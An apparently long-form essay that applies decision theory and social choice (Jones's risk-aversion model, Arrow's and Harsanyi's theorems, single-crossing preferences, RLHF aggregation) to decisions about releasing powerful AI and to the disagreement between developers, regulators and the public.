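None of these surveys measured risk aversion. In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones wrote "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" next to the result that a planner with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would take a 33% risk. This is a reasonable guess, and Growiec and Prettner made a similar one about political and business leaders, but neither guess was based on measurements. Starting a company may show overconfidence rather than a taste for risk. Founders can also usually try again if a company fails, which they could not do after an existential catastrophe.

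### What regulators have required

Regulators' rules show how much risk they accept. Aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The promise of AI's power*, the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions discusses applying the same standard to AI.

Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, made a similar comparison with aviation and nuclear power. He said that both industries would treat the risks experts see in AI as "intolerable" (University of Queensland, 2026). The experts' estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk under business as usual, and for five of them even with practical safety measures. The study's examples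 of a catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single large hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert could give a high estimate without expecting AI to kill anyone.

Governments have required much less of AI developers. In Australia, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argues that AI-specific rules should be a "last resort". It prefers existing privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws because it believes badly designed rules could hold back innovation. Between 78% and 93% of experts rated the Australian government's measures as inadequate for the AI risks they were considering, according to The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*. The European Union and California, by contrast, have passed AI-specific laws.

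President Trump has opposed slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China, Ortutay and Sanders report. The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning that followed Coxon's resignation, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). But *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

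Officials may be stricter about aircraft than about AI for reasons other than their attitudes to risk. An engineer can test an aircraft part thousands of times and estimate how often it fails. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that AI developers often test a few selected dangers and make no serious attempt to cover all the routes to harm. Officials can't compare a danger with a cutoff until somebody has estimated it. Those who allow a release may also think the risk is tiny, or that blocking the release would only help China.

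### Why actions don't reveal γ

Suppose a developer believes that a new system carries a 10% risk of extinction and builds it anyway. All we learn is that 10% is below the developer's cutoff for that particular choice. The cutoff depends on γ, but also on what the developer expects to gain and what would happen otherwise. Economists call this an identification problem, because several explanations fit the same behaviour. In Jones's single-gamble model, they include these:

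| What the developer expects | Values of γ that fit building at a 10% risk |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, no change in mortality | about 1.5 or lower |
| 10% growth and mortality halved | at least 1 to 3 |
| a rival who would otherwise build at a 12% risk | any |

Money alone can justify the 10% risk only if γ is low, but the prospect of halving mortality can justify it even at γ = 3.

When there is a rival, building gives a 90% chance of the good outcome and standing aside gives an 88% chance, so anyone who prefers the good outcome to extinction should build, whatever their γ. Some developers reason this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which treats the race as a collective action problem, reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because he thinks the race would happen without him.

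This argument needs the rival to be close to certain. If the rival would build only with probability *q*, and the developer's cutoff without any rival is δ*, building is better when

$$q>\frac{0.10-\delta^*}{0.12-\delta^*}$$

With growth alone, δ* is 4.9% at γ = 2, so *q* must be above about 72%. At γ = 3, δ* falls to 1.9% and *q* must be above about 80%. A more risk-averse developer therefore needs to be only slightly surer about the rival.

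The argument also works only if the developer's system replaces the rival's. If the rival builds regardless and the two risks are independent, humanity survives both with a probability of 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%. That is worse than the 88% if only the rival builds, whatever γ is. A developer who cites a rival as a reason to build should therefore explain how building first would stop the rival or make the rival's system safer.

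The same problem applies to people who oppose a release, because a high enough estimate of the danger explains their opposition whatever their γ.

### Questions that could separate the explanations

A survey could specify the odds, the benefits and the alternative, then ask people for the highest risk they would accept. It should stipulate that everyone agrees on the probability and that nobody else will build the system. It could then present gains in wealth and gains in health separately.

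For example, one question could offer to make everyone ten times richer overnight, with no change in health. Another could offer to halve mortality, with no extra income. Under Jones's assumptions, people with different values of γ would give these answers:

| γ | Highest acceptable risk for ten times the income | Highest acceptable risk for half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 26% |
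| 3 | 2.5% | 25% |

We can learn much about γ only from the question about income. SARA offered longer lives and a solution to climate change together, so even precise answers would have revealed little about γ. The health question is still useful as a check. Someone who accepts a 2.5% risk for wealth and a 25% risk for health fits the model with γ = 3, whereas someone who refuses a 1% risk for either probably has another objection.

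Further questions could test for those objections. A survey could ask whether people would accept the same odds and benefits in an operation that endangers only themselves. If somebody accepts a 5% risk of death in surgery but refuses a 5% risk of extinction, they may be thinking about future generations or other people's consent. The survey could ask developers whether they would still build if they knew no rival would. It could also ask everyone to estimate the danger and benefits of a real release, which would show how far they disagree about the facts.

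Developers, regulators and the public would need to answer the same survey questions anonymously, given Coxon's claim about executives. Their choices would still be hypothetical, and the survey could not show whether people's utility curves keep the same shape at incomes nobody has ever had. But it would measure much more about risk attitudes than asking whether AI is moving too fast.

### How much of the dispute is about facts

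The public's forecasts for one kind of AI disaster are lower than those of experts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). We would expect the public's forecasts to be higher than the experts' if it opposed fast development because it exaggerated the dangers.

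A disaster that kills 50 people is very different from extinction, so this doesn't show that the public's estimates are lower for all AI risks. In October 2025, one in four Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years, according to the polling company Roy Morgan. Those who saw "a risk" could have meant a probability of 1% or 50%.

Members of the public also disagree with one another, partly depending on how much they know about AI. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79% of the people who knew most about AI's current abilities called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. However, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

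Experts are at least as divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. Its survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This could be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to study them.

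A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean of about 50% on a similar question before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public, and the two surveys worded the question differently and took place in different years.

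The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also gave very different answers depending on how fast AI improves. They estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Even with rapid progress, the median is only 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, far below Hubinger's estimate for a worse outcome within ten years.

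In the three-group example, regulators would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for faster growth. If we treat the experts' figures as probabilities of extinction, which overstates that danger, the regulators would approve at 2% and refuse at 10%. Rapid progress might raise their cutoff above 10%, but only if it lengthened lives. New evidence about the danger or about medicine could therefore change their decision in either direction, even if their attitude to risk stayed the same.

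## What Arrow's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

Even if developers, regulators and the public agreed on every fact about AI, somebody would still have to turn their different rankings of policies into one decision. A majority vote does this without contradiction when there are two options, such as releasing a system or not, but can produce contradictions when there are three.

Suppose society can release a powerful system now, release it slowly through a few licensed companies, or ban it for a long time. The three groups rank these policies as follows:

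| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | release now | slow release | ban |
| Regulators | slow release | ban | release now |
| Public | ban | release now | slow release |

The public ranks slow release last because it thinks licences would concentrate power in a few companies. It would prefer no release, but if there is one, it wants everybody to have access.

If each group has one vote, every option loses to another by two votes to one. Developers and the public prefer releasing now to slow release, developers and regulators prefer slow release to a ban, and regulators and the public prefer a ban to releasing now. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered cycles of this kind in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

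Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the outcome. If the groups first vote between releasing now and slow release, releasing now wins but then loses to the ban. Starting with slow release against the ban leads to releasing now, and starting with the ban against releasing now leads to slow release.

### Arrow's five conditions

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, and a cleverer rule might avoid the cycle. In 1951 Arrow asked which aggregation rules could meet a list of modest conditions. He assumed a finite number of people, each of whom ranks a fixed set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The conditions are:

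- Unrestricted preferences: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: society's ranking is always complete and transitive, so it never contains a cycle.
- Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
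- No dictator: there is nobody whose strict preferences society always adopts, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that if there are three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Independence is the least obvious of them, and the Borda count shows why someone might want it. This rule gives points for each place in a person's ranking. With four policies, first place earns four points, second three, third two and last one. Suppose the fourth policy in our example is a slow release with pointless extra paperwork. If all three groups rank it last, the other three policies tie with nine points each. If the groups then decide that the paperwork isn't so bad and move that policy to just below ordinary slow release, slow release still has nine points, but releasing now falls to eight and the ban to seven. Slow release wins, although no group has changed how it ranks the original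 three policies.

A rule like this lets people influence a result by proposing bad options or by lying about how they rank them. But the positions of other options can contain useful information. Somebody who puts five policies between slow release and a ban may care more about the difference than somebody who puts none there. Independence prevents a rule from using that information, so some critics think the condition is too strong.

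### Why the conditions conflict

One proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if society strictly prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does, regardless of what others want. The Pareto principle makes the whole population decisive. The proof shows that some smaller group must also be decisive, then a smaller one still, until only one person remains.

The proof first shows that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on *x* over *y* even when everyone else prefers *y*, and take any third option, *z*. The rule must handle every combination of rankings, including one where the group ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, while everyone else ranks *y* above both *x* and *z*.

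The group gets its way, so society prefers *x* to *y*. Everybody prefers *y* to *z*, so by the Pareto principle society does too. By transitivity, society prefers *x* to *z*. We haven't assumed anything about how the people outside the group rank *x* against *z*, and by independence society's ranking of these two options depends only on how individuals rank them against each other. So the group gets its way on *x* over *z* whatever the others think. Repeating the argument with different options covers every pair.

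Next, suppose developers and regulators are decisive when they agree, and the three groups have the rankings in the policy cycle. Developers and regulators both prefer slow release to a ban, so society does too. Because society's ranking is complete, it either puts releasing now above a ban or ranks a ban at least as high as releasing now.

If society ranks releasing now above the ban, it follows the developers alone, since regulators and the public both prefer the ban. The developers are then decisive by themselves over every pair of options. Otherwise, society ranks the ban at least as high as releasing now. It ranks slow release above the ban, so by transitivity it also ranks slow release above releasing now. Only the regulators prefer slow release to releasing now, so they are decisive by themselves.

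By the same argument, any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Because the population is finite, repeating the argument eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

This proof works only if a policy cycle is possible. If there are good reasons to think people will never have rankings like those in the table, a rule doesn't have to handle them, and the proof fails.

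### Why differences in risk attitude don't create this cycle

The three groups in the earlier example differed only in γ. People who differ only in this way can't produce the policy cycle, as long as greater risk comes with greater reward. To see why, take Jones's utility function with today's consumption set to 1 and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption:

$$u_\gamma(c)=6+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

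or 6 + log *c* when γ = 1. With death at zero, life at today's consumption has a utility of 6 whatever a person's γ.

A 1% rise in consumption raises this utility by about 1/*v* per cent, where *v* is again the value of a year of life. For γ above 1, it is

$$v_\gamma(c)=6c^{\gamma-1}+\frac{c^{\gamma-1}-1}{\gamma-1}$$

Everyone's *v* starts at 6 but rises faster for people with a higher γ, so each further rise in consumption adds a smaller percentage to their utility.

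Now compare two policies. The safer one has a probability of extinction *p* and gives survivors consumption *c*. The riskier one has a higher probability, *q*, and gives survivors a higher consumption, *d*. A person prefers the safer policy if (1 − *p*)*u*(*c*) is greater than (1 − *q*)*u*(*d*), or in other words if

$$\frac{u_\gamma(d)}{u_\gamma(c)}<\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The right side is the same for everyone with the same beliefs. The left side falls as γ rises, because moving from *c* to *d* increases utility by a smaller percentage. So if one person prefers the safer policy, everyone more risk averse does too, provided that neither policy leaves survivors poorer than they are today. Economists call this property single crossing, because if we order people by γ, their preference between the two policies changes at most once.

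In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2023) give a more general version, which they take from the economist Ian Jewitt and others. Each option has a curve showing the chance that it turns out worse than any given level. If the safer option's curve starts below the riskier option's and crosses it only once, then whenever someone prefers the safer option, everyone more risk averse does too. Discounting averages utility over future years much as expected utility averages it over possible outcomes, so this result also covers policies under which consumption keeps growing. The outcomes don't have to be amounts of money either. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) defines "less risk-averse than" for any finite set of outcomes, which can include death.

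Pease and Whitmeyer's theorem concerns choices that remain safer whatever probabilities a person assigns. Keeping a status quo whose outcome is certain is safer in this sense than a release that leads to either extinction or prosperity. Greater risk aversion could lead a supporter of such a release to oppose it, but could never lead an opponent to support it, however likely either of them thinks extinction is.

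To apply this to the three groups, suppose releasing now gives 10% growth with a 6% risk of extinction, slow release gives 5% growth with a 2% risk, and a ban gives the usual 2% growth with no risk. The table shows each group's expected utility in Jones's single-gamble model, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the ban is 100.

| Group | γ | Release now | Slow release | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
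| Developers | 1.01 | 145 | 118 | 100 |
| Regulators | 2 | 98.8 | 101.2 | 100 |
| Public | 3 | 95.8 | 99.3 | 100 |

Slow release beats releasing now because regulators and the public prefer it, and it beats the ban because developers and regulators prefer it. There is no cycle, and the regulators, who have the middle γ, get their first choice.

### The median attitude to risk decides

This works for any odd number of voters. If the person with the median γ prefers the safer of two policies, everyone more risk averse agrees, and together they form a majority. If the median person prefers the riskier policy, the same is true of everyone less risk averse. The majority's ranking is therefore always the median person's, which is complete and transitive because that person maximises expected utility. The median person isn't a dictator, because somebody else may be in the middle if people's attitudes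 change.

The political economist Paul Rothstein studied rankings with this structure in 1990. In *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, Gans and Smart (1996) showed that several conditions economists had used to guarantee a stable majority choice either implied single crossing or were equivalent to it. The guarantee is weaker with an even number of voters because there can be ties. Strict majority preferences still can't form a cycle, but ties may not be transitive (*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, 2022).

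Duncan Black had proved a better-known median result in 1948, for cases where each person has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Single crossing doesn't require this. If slow release carried almost as much risk as releasing now but brought little growth, many people might consider it the worst of the three options, but the median person would still decide.

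The median depends on who votes. With one vote per group, the regulators are in the middle and society chooses slow release. With one vote per person, almost all voters are members of the public, so the ban wins. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and includes future generations, who can't vote but whose existence is at stake. He argues that someone has to answer it before any aggregation starts, because a vote on who may vote also needs a list of voters.

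The public's ranking in the policy cycle can't come from risk aversion. The public ranks slow release below both releasing now and a ban, while the regulators rank it above both. The public would have to be less risk averse than the regulators to prefer releasing now to slow release, but more risk averse than them to prefer a ban to slow release.

The cycle comes from the public's view of licensing. With the growth rates and risks in the last table, the public would rank slow release below releasing now if it thought living under a few powerful companies would reduce the value of life by 4%. Evidence that licensing wouldn't concentrate power could therefore end the cycle without changing anyone's attitude to risk. If licensing would concentrate power, regulators could look for a form of slow release that avoids this.

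Policies that bring different kinds of benefit can complicate the result. In Jones's model, the developers prefer a system that gives 10% growth at a 4% risk of extinction to one that halves mortality, leaves growth at 2% and carries a 20% risk. The public, which is more risk-averse, prefers the second system for its longer lives, despite the higher risk of extinction. This disagreement doesn't create a cycle by itself, because people still divide at a single value of γ. But someone free to design gambles with many possible outcomes could make people with a middling γ disagree with those on both sides, and could create a cycle from differences in risk attitude alone.

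### Utility numbers without comparisons

The rules covered by Arrow's theorem use only rankings, so they ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities contain more information, but in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that using them doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare one person's utilities with another's.

Ben's utilities from the earlier example show why. They were 0.90 for a release and 0.98 for the status quo, but on other scales they could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. Two numbers on such a scale tell us only which is larger. Independence restricts the rule to the utilities of the two options being compared, so they provide no more information than a ranking would, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

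We could say something about the strength of Ben's preference by comparing it with his preference between other options, such as prosperity and extinction. Rules that normalise everyone's utilities and add them up do this, so they give up independence.

Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved another impossibility result in 1977 for procedures that turn individual utility functions into a social one, using a version of independence adapted to utilities. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows that when people satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a rule that treats them all alike can meet Arrow's conditions only if each person divides the basic outcomes into two classes, good and bad, and is indifferent within each class. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives has preferences like this, but most people also care about how they live.

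Interpersonal comparisons do provide a way out. Suppose everybody accepts the following numbers as measures of how good each policy would be for each group, on one common scale:

| Policy | Developers | Regulators | Public | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 12 | 1 | 5 | **18** | 60 | 1 |
| Slow release | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | **168** | 4 |
| Ban | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 150 | **5** |

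The groups rank the policies exactly as they did in the cycle, but adding up the numbers gives a complete and transitive ranking with releasing now at the top. Multiplying the numbers puts slow release first, and looking only at the worst-off group puts the ban first. Each method also respects the Pareto principle and independence. Comparing the groups' numbers therefore removes the contradiction, but society must still choose a method.

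Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, write all three methods as special cases of one formula:

$$W_q=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

When *q* is 1, this is the average, which ranks policies in the same order as the total. As *q* approaches 0, it ranks policies by the product of the numbers, and as *q* falls towards minus infinity, it depends only on the lowest number. Berdoz and Wattenhofer explain that the kinds of comparison we can make between people largely determine which values of *q* are available. They define an AI system as aligned if it always maximises expected social welfare, discounted over time. In the example, three systems could each meet this definition with a different *q* and choose different policies.

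Grades are another way to compare people's judgments. If each person grades every policy as good, acceptable, poor or intolerable, society can rank policies by their median grades and meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework left this out. But the grades need to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If the public calls a 2% risk intolerable and developers use the word only for risks of 40% or more, the median grade combines very different standards. When people's thresholds can differ this much, a result close to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

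### Does a society need a coherent ranking?

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had taken a property of individual choice and demanded it of a group. He argued that a society has no mind, so it isn't irrational for its majority preferences to form a cycle. He also saw some benefit in cycles, because if majorities keep shifting, no group is always on the losing side, and society can try a policy and later replace it.

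Buchanan is right that nobody in the policy cycle is making a mistake. Arrow replied in 1963 that transitivity is still useful, because it keeps the final choice from depending on the path taken to reach it. Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. Suppose a committee divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each and then chooses among the winners. Its choice is path independent if every way of dividing the options leads to the same result. Majority voting fails this test in the policy cycle, where a chair who wants a ban can get it by scheduling it last. Arrow's reply rests on people's interest in stopping whoever controls the agenda from controlling the outcome, so it doesn't require society to have a mind.

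Path independence requires slightly less than Arrow's full condition, because strict preferences must be transitive but ties needn't be. Sen found a rule that satisfies this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule creates an oligarchy. Society strictly prefers one option to another if all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can block a strict preference that goes against their own. If developers, regulators and the public are all oligarchs, society is indifferent between all three policies in the cycle, because the groups don't agree on any pair.

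Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't solve the problem either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that only pick a winner.

Buchanan's defence of cycles also assumes that society can undo its choices. Suppose society starts with a ban and votes on each alternative that somebody proposes. A majority replaces the ban with slow release, and another majority replaces slow release with releasing now. A majority would then like to bring back the ban, but by that time the system may have escaped control or copies of it may be all over the world. Voting therefore ends at the one policy that nobody can reverse, even though two of the three groups prefer the ban. A group that loses a vote on ordinary legislation can hope to win next time, but it has much less reason to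 accept a cycle that ends in an irreversible release.

### Does the theorem make it impossible to align AI with society?

Some researchers apply Arrow's theorem to the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's possible answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. When people disagree, the method has to combine their preferences. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses the theorems of Arrow and Sen to argue that there is no unique democratic voting rule for combining them and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

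Mishra states Arrow's theorem with the Pareto principle, independence, transitivity and the absence of a dictator, but omits the condition that the voting rule must work for all possible preferences. Without that condition the theorem is false, and majority voting with single-crossing preferences is a counterexample. People's opinions about chatbot answers may well be too varied to be single-crossing, but that needs to be checked with data.

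The theorem also leaves open whether only one voting rule meets most of Arrow's conditions. Many do, and they can choose different answers. In one of Mishra's examples, 45% of people put answer 2 first, 30% put answer 1 first and 25% put answer 3 first. Answer 2 wins if we count only first places. If we drop answer 3 and count its supporters' second choices, answer 1 wins by 55% to 45%. Two companies could therefore train different systems on identical feedback. Mishra recommends that they publish their voting rules, which is sensible whether or not Arrow's theorem applies.

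Developers who use the standard training method already give up one of Arrow's conditions. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the method's optimal solution ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. That ranking is complete and transitive, but the method violates independence, so the ranking of two answers can depend on what people think of the others, as it did with the paperwork policy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points to research showing that the method can also give minority groups too little weight. These problems are good reasons to look for better rules, but they don't show that every rule is unacceptable.

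Mishra's claim about universal alignment relies on a different theorem of Sen's, about private choices. In Sen's example, a prude and a more broad-minded man each have the right to decide whether to read a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Respecting both men's rights means ranking nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the other man reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it, so adding the Pareto principle creates a cycle.

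The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. A chatbot can often avoid it by following each user's wishes about their own conversations and ignoring their wishes about other people's. Mishra's recommendation to align systems narrowly with particular groups is similar. This approach can't help with a release that might kill everyone, because that decision can't be made separately for each person.

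Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that Arrow's theorem generally rules out a complete social ranking, but they point out that people agree on many of the most important comparisons. They call an AI system socially aligned if it never acts against these shared preferences, which is a more modest goal than following a complete ranking. Where society has no shared preference, the system and its operator may be free to choose, or governments may need to settle the conflict.

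This is a good answer to the claim that alignment is impossible, since a system can refuse to help with murder even if society can't rank every tax policy. It helps less with the release decision, because the groups in the policy cycle agree only that the paperwork makes slow release worse. That agreement rules out one policy and leaves the other three.

Korinek and Balwit also allow near-universal agreement to count, which would settle more cases. A high enough threshold also rules out cycles. Nobody with a transitive ranking can support all three steps of a three-policy cycle, so average support for the steps can't exceed two-thirds. With ten policies, it can't exceed 90%. A standard of more than 90% therefore can't produce a cycle among ten policies or fewer, but it will often produce no decision. In the SARA survey, 80% of Australians supported a ten-year delay, which would meet a two-thirds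 standard but not one above 90%.

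## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem

Unanimous agreement alone settles few decisions about AI. But in 1955 Harsanyi proved that if society must both respect unanimous agreement and follow the expected-utility axioms, it can combine its members' preferences in only one way. It must give each person's utility a fixed weight and add up the results.

The theorem has three assumptions. Each person's preferences over a set of lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Now take any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions *U*₁ to *U*ₙ for the individuals and *W* for society. There are constants *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every lottery *L*,

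$$W(L)=a_1U_1(L)+\dots+a_nU_n(L)+b$$

Mongin and Pivato note that if we require only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights can be negative, so society could count somebody's gain as a loss. If we add the rest of the Pareto principle, we can choose weights that are all positive.

### Why society has to add

The proof is easiest to see with two people. On a graph with Ana's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, every lottery is a point. If two lotteries share a point, Ana and Ben are both indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the lottery's position on the graph.

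Next, suppose a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries. Ana's expected utility from the coin toss is halfway between her expected utilities from the two lotteries, and the same is true for Ben, so the coin toss lies midway between the lotteries' points on the graph. Society also follows the axioms, so its utility at the midpoint is halfway between its utilities at those two points. The same reasoning works for any other odds. Society's utility must therefore change at a constant rate along every straight line on the graph, and the only functions that do this are weighted sums plus a constant. The points that society considers equally good then form parallel straight lines, whose slope shows how much of Ana's utility society would give up for one unit of Ben's.

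*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI should combine everyone's preferences, gives a good reason why society shouldn't prefer one option to another when all its members are indifferent. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI that does what people would want if they knew more.) Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but society strictly prefers B. Mix A with a tiny chance of prosperity, and mix B with the same tiny chance of extinction. Everyone now prefers the mixture with A. If the chance is small enough, though, society still prefers the mixture with B, overruling a preference that all its members share.

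Other ways of combining utilities run into the same trouble. Suppose society judges each outcome by whoever is worse off. It can toss a coin that gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, or the reverse, or it can give both of them 0.4 for certain. Ana and Ben both prefer the coin toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each, but society chooses 0.4 because somebody ends up with 0 whichever way the coin lands. (The economist Peter Diamond argued that society may have good reasons of fairness to break the independence axiom, which would also block the theorem.)

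Each person's weight must also be the same on every subject. In an example from a comment under the forum post, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would rather cure breast cancer. But if society doubles Alice's weight on breast cancer and Bob's on prostate cancer, because these diseases mostly affect women and men respectively, the totals are 180 for breast cancer and 210 for prostate cancer, so society picks the cure that both value less. A government that gave regulators extra weight on safety and developers extra weight on growth could make the same mistake.

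### Different attitudes to risk are allowed

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of anyone's utility function. The utilities of developers with γ = 1.01, regulators with γ = 2 and a public with γ = 3 can all be added together, as long as everybody uses the same probabilities. This makes Harsanyi's theorem the strongest case for using expected utility in collective decisions. Anyone who objects that people's attitudes to risk differ too much for this has to say which of the theorem's assumptions they reject.

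Arrow's theorem doesn't conflict with Harsanyi's, because Arrow's conditions restrict how a rule responds when people's preferences change, while Harsanyi considers one set of preferences at a time. If those preferences change, Harsanyi's conditions allow society to use completely different weights.

### The missing weights

The same freedom makes the theorem hard to apply. Take the three-group example, where success means survival with 10% growth, and give each group a utility of 0 for extinction and 1 for success. A release with a risk *p* then has an expected utility of 1 − *p* for everybody. The status quo has a utility of 0.65 for developers, 0.951 for regulators and 0.981 for the public, which is 1 minus each group's risk cutoff. With weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, society should approve the release if

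$$p<\sum_i w_i\,p_i^*$$

where *p*ᵢ* is the cutoff of group *i*. Equal weights give a social cutoff of 13.9%, the plain average of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%.

We could just as well give each group a utility of 0 for extinction and 1 for the status quo. Success is then worth 1.54 to developers, 1.05 to regulators and 1.02 to the public, and equal weights give a cutoff of 16.9%. Setting the status quo at 0 and success at 1 changes the cutoff much more. Extinction is then worth −1.9 to developers but −52 to the public, so the public's aversion to extinction dominates the sum.

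| Utilities that all groups share | Weights (developers : regulators : public) | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| extinction 0, status quo 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 16.9% |
| extinction 0, success 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 13.9% |
| status quo 0, success 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 4.0% |
| extinction 0, success 1 | 1 : 1 : 98 | 2.3% |

A release with a 10% risk passes in the top two rows and fails in the others. One with a 3% risk fails only in the bottom row.

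We can't use data about choices to determine which row is right, because each group makes exactly the same choices on every scale. A perfect survey of risk attitudes would only give us more accurate values for the three cutoffs. Even "equal weights" depends on a judgment about what the groups have in common, and the table contains three different ones: an equal stake in staying alive as they are, in the whole range from extinction to success, or in the gains.

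For this one decision, the theorem adds little to the Pareto principle. All the groups would accept any risk below 1.9% and refuse any above 35%, and suitable weights can produce any cutoff in between. The theorem adds more across decisions, because society must use the same weights for each. Suppose it weights the groups equally, with each group's utility set to 0 for extinction and 1 for growth-only success. Its cutoff for AI that also halves mortality is then about 38%. A government that accepted the 13.9% cutoff for growth-only AI but set the other at 5% would have to abandon those weights.

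### Imagining being anyone

Harsanyi had already suggested a source for the weights in 1953. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming each member of society, with that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. If the observer satisfies the axioms, and agrees with Ben about which of two situations would be better for Ben, then the observer ranks policies by the average of everyone's utilities.

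Suppose 98 of every 100 people are members of the public, one is a developer and one is a regulator. An observer who sets everyone's utility at 0 for extinction and 1 for success gets the 2.3% in the table, but the argument doesn't require that scale. The observer must set the units by deciding whether being Ana after a successful release is better than being Ben in the status quo, and by how much.

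Mongin and Pivato question whether anyone can make this judgment. Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's characteristics, they observe, but presumably not all of them. If she sets aside all her own preferences, she has more or less given up her identity, so it is unclear who is judging. The philosopher John Rawls rejected the equal probabilities. He argued that people who don't know who they will be should make the worst position as good as possible.

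Another difficulty is that Harsanyi's observer treats a chance of being someone else exactly like a chance of a different outcome. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that this assumption forces the observer to ignore fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. Without it, the observer can transform each person's expected utility by a different curve before adding. This accounts for differences in risk attitude, but we then have to choose a curve for each person, while Harsanyi's approach requires only a weight.

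### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, then adds up the utilities with equal weights, without using imaginary observers. This resembles range voting, in which voters give every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins. In the three-group example, it gives 13.9% if each group counts once.

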